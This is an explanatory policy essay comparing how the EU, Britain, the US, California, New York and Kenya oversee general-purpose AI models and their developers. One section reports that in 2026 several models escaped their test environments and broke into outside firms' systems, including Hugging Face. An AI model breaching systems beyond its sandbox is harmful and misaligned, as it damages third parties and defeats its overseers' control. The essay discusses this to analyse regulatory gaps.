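With a bigger budget, South Africa's Information Regulator could investigate many more lenders, but it would still struggle to examine the general-purpose model behind a lender's software. The company that trained the model probably has no office in the country. Even if that company handed the model over, the regulator would need specialists to test it.

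### Why models need a different kind of oversight

A country may have thousands of lenders, clinics and recruiters that use AI in different ways, but only a few companies can train the most capable models, and nearly all are in the United States or China. A regulator of models therefore has few companies to watch, though each case is large and technical. If 3,000 organisations use the same model, one good test of it could reveal a fault that inspecting each organisation would miss.

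Good tests require access that the public doesn't have, such as time with a model before release or a version without its safeguards. They also require experts in fields like hacking and chemistry, with skills that a bank examiner would rarely need. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such test, which the company Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry.

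The harms can also occur in any sector, because a model that can break into a bank's computers can break into a hospital's or a ministry's.

### The EU's single enforcer

Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers had to follow those rules from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. 高 explains that since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, evaluate the models, and order companies to fix or withdraw them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

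The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If they spent half their time on evaluations, and each evaluation took four people three months, they could finish 18 a year, which might cover the main developers. A few companies that contested every request could use up the other half of their time.

Outsiders can help with detection. The Commission has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from companies that build on a model, and reports from people who work with developers. A scientific panel can also warn the Commission that a model poses a systemic risk.

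So far the EU's AI Office has mostly asked companies for information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, which ones affected the EU, and what they had changed since (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted officials to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

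The AI Office is part of the Commission, which limits its independence. Novelli and colleagues compared this arrangement with an independent agency and preferred a hybrid, with some tasks in a Commission department and others in separate agencies. The Commission also wants American agreement on global AI rules, which could make it reluctant to fine an American developer.

### Testing without regulatory power

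Britain's AI Security Institute tests models but can't regulate their developers. It is a directorate of the science and technology department and relies on companies giving it access voluntarily. Companies may be franker with a body that can't fine them, but they can also stop cooperating. In October the government proposed powers to test foreign developers' systems, which would change that relationship. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow.

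The institute publishes findings that other governments can use. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. No regulator can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so restrictions on a closed model may delay the spread of its abilities by only a few months.

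The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), does similar work. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

In April the Commerce Department hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting head since. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the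 Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might alter or suppress findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

An executive order in June added a separate voluntary process for judging models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency sets a classified threshold and decides which models exceed it. Developers that take part then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official writes and applies the standard, and recommends adding a check by research centres that work for the government and take no money from developers.

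CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the AI testing framework it finalised in August (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In June, a House committee advanced Representative Obernolte's bill to put the Commerce Department's centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

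### California and New York

California and New York gave oversight of the most capable AI models to existing state bodies. Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, the largest developers must publish their safety practices and report critical incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

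California's approach relies on companies to manage risks and on officials to check what they disclose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, supports it as a way to gather evidence for later laws, but recommends that California build more capacity to evaluate models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill before it passed.

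New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, adds an office to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the office has no enforcement record yet.

California may soon go further. In November a state report recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and after release, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes a proposed power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. These proposals are not yet law, but Governor Newsom has signed two related bills. One sets up a framework for independent organisations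 that assess models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. With outside testers, the state would not have to hire all the specialists itself, but it would still need some to judge the testers' work.

| Body | Known money and staff | Power over developers | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 people in the evaluation unit | Can demand access, order withdrawal and fine | Requests for information; no publicly known fine |
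| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year | None; tests by agreement | Published test results |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | None; tests by agreement | Helped develop a chemistry test; stopped publishing safety reports |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | No separate figure | Receive reports; can seek penalties | First major test case fell below the reporting threshold |
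| New York's financial department | No separate figure | Will receive reports and can seek penalties | Law starts in January 2027 |

### When a test reaches someone else's computers

In 2026 several companies' models got out of their test environments and into the systems of outside firms. In the best-known case, OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Police can investigate a break-in in any country, but criminal guilt usually depends on what a person intended. A regulator would ask whether the company had taken reasonable precautions.

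The EU had clearly made its AI Office responsible for overseeing the most capable models, but the break-in came shortly before the office gained its enforcement powers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The office can now demand the test records, and it doesn't have to decide whether the case falls under banking, health or telecoms.

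Britain's institute could have studied the models with the developer's agreement, but it couldn't have ordered the tests to stop. The US Commerce Department's centre had no such power either. The executive order's process applies shortly before a model's release, but a model can do harm long before then, while its developer is still testing it.

California had a competent office and a law already in force, but the state decided that the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That fits the law's narrow definitions, which count a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, thought that Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill. With a lower threshold, an emergency office might receive hundreds of minor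 reports and overlook the serious one. But the office could hardly learn from the most discussed AI incident of the year if nobody had to report it.

Regulating AI only by sector would have left a gap here, because Hugging Face is not a bank or a hospital, and a data protection authority could act only if the intruder had reached personal data.

### The hospital in Nairobi and the developer abroad

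If a similar break-in hit a Kenyan company, the police could use the country's 2018 cybercrime law, and the data protection office could ask the company how it had protected its customers' data. But Kenya's proposed AI commissioner would have little power over the AI developer.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, an analysis from the University of Nairobi, Latif (2026) explains that the bill's duties fall on people who develop or use AI systems in Kenya. The commissioner's powers to enter premises and demand records are also written for targets in Kenya. Latif gives the example of a hospital tool built on a model from the United States, which another firm might adapt in Ireland and a cloud company registered in the Netherlands might host. If the tool makes an error that injures a patient in Nairobi, the local company that deployed it is responsible for the harm. The developer, which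 chose the training data and the design, owes no duty under the bill.

The same applies to a bank that builds its credit-scoring system on a foreign model. The bank must assess the risks, but it may be unable to find out why the model treats some postal addresses as a sign of bad credit. Latif considers the lack of any rules for the underlying models the bill's biggest structural gap.

The bill can still protect patients and borrowers. A hospital can stop using a faulty tool, and a bank can go back to its old method of assessing loan applicants. These are often the quickest remedies, and neither needs the developer's cooperation. But they come only after somebody notices the harm, and they don't stop a model that attacks a Kenyan company from abroad.

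### What a weak state can do about foreign models

A country could let companies into its market only if they follow its rules, as the EU does. Latif thinks Kenya lacks the leverage to do this alone but has a legal basis for claiming authority over foreign companies whose systems have effects there. Kenya used the same principle in 2020 to tax digital companies with no local office. Latif suggests that foreign developers whose systems Kenyans use for high-risk purposes should register, provide technical documents and have those systems assessed. South Korea's law already puts duties on foreign operators with Korean users.

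A government can have a legal claim over a developer without the means to enforce it. After several Nigerian agencies fined Meta, the company told a court in 2025 that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria. Most developers earn much less in Kenya than Meta does in Nigeria, so they could leave more easily, which would hurt the users who depended on their models. A developer would probably agree to register and appoint a local representative because both cost little, but a demand for full tests of every model might drive it away.

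A country can also use its authority over local firms. Its central bank, for example, could bar lenders from using a general-purpose model unless they can provide basic documents about it. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to prepare such information for companies that build on their models, so sharing it with a bank in Nairobi would take developers almost no extra work.

Countries can rely on other states' oversight, as many drug regulators do when they accept a foreign agency's review of a medicine and check only the points that differ locally. Kenya benefits similarly from EU rules, which, Latif notes, apply to the foreign models its own software depends on.

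A regulator can't rely on another country's findings if they are secret. Companies send much of their documentation to the AI Office in confidence, and CAISSI has stopped publishing its safety reports. Foreign testers also choose their priorities for their own voters and may miss local problems, such as a model giving worse medical advice in Swahili than in English.

African governments could share the cost of testing. A copy of CAISSI, the cheapest testing body here with a known budget, would cost $10 million a year, one and a half times as much as Kenya's whole data protection office. If the African Union's 55 members split that equally, each would pay about $182,000 a year. They would also be in a stronger position if they asked developers for access together.

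The African Union has been slow to set up shared rules and regulators. Its 2014 convention on cybersecurity and data protection took effect only in 2023, when enough countries had ratified it. In 2019, member states adopted the treaty creating the African Medicines Agency, which got its first director-general in 2025. An equivalent of the EU's AI Office would require even more agreement, because members would have to let it fine companies directly.

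Smaller groups of countries have moved faster. In 2013 Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing applications for new medicines jointly, but each country still made its own final decision. The same method would suit AI. Four countries could each lend two specialists, test one model together and share the report. Each regulator would then enforce its own law against local banks or hospitals that use the model. Regional enforcement is also possible, since the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa already has a competition commission that can fine companies across its 21 member states.

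Each of these options needs people in the country who can read the reports and apply them. Eight specialists at an illustrative $60,000 each would cost $480,000 a year, about 7% of the budget of Kenya's data protection office. They could run tests in local languages, advise the central bank on what documents to demand, and record incidents in a form that other countries could use. They could work in an existing agency rather than a new regulator, but either way the law would have to let them help other regulators.

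### Is the case for centralising stronger for models?

The case for a new AI regulator is much stronger for models than for uses. A single team can test a model once on behalf of every sector, and it has enough work to employ full-time specialists whom a health or labour regulator would need only occasionally. The break-ins also affected several sectors, unlike a refused loan. Supporters of using existing regulators can't easily argue that a banking supervisor knows more about models, because it usually doesn't.

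Concentrating this work in one body is risky. In eight months the American centre lost two directors, stopped publishing and came under closer White House control. If no other body tested models, the public would have no independent findings. Extra testers, like extra enforcers, help only if they don't all miss the same faults. British, European and Californian officials answer to different governments, so they are more independent of each other than two agencies under one minister. But they depend on the same few companies for access, and a developer that misled one of them could mislead them all.

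Models and their uses are also less distinct than the division between two kinds of regulator suggests. A chatbot that a developer sells directly to the public is both a model and a product. A model that passes every test can still do harm in a clinic whose staff trust it too much, and a health inspector is more likely to notice that than an expert on hacking is.

In most countries, a dedicated regulator of the most capable AI models would have no developers to supervise. A regulator in Nairobi could write to companies in San Francisco, but its staff would probably do more good testing those companies' models in Swahili for Kenya's central bank and health ministry. The argument for one strong regulator of models applies mainly to the United States, China and the EU, whose governments can compel developers to answer.
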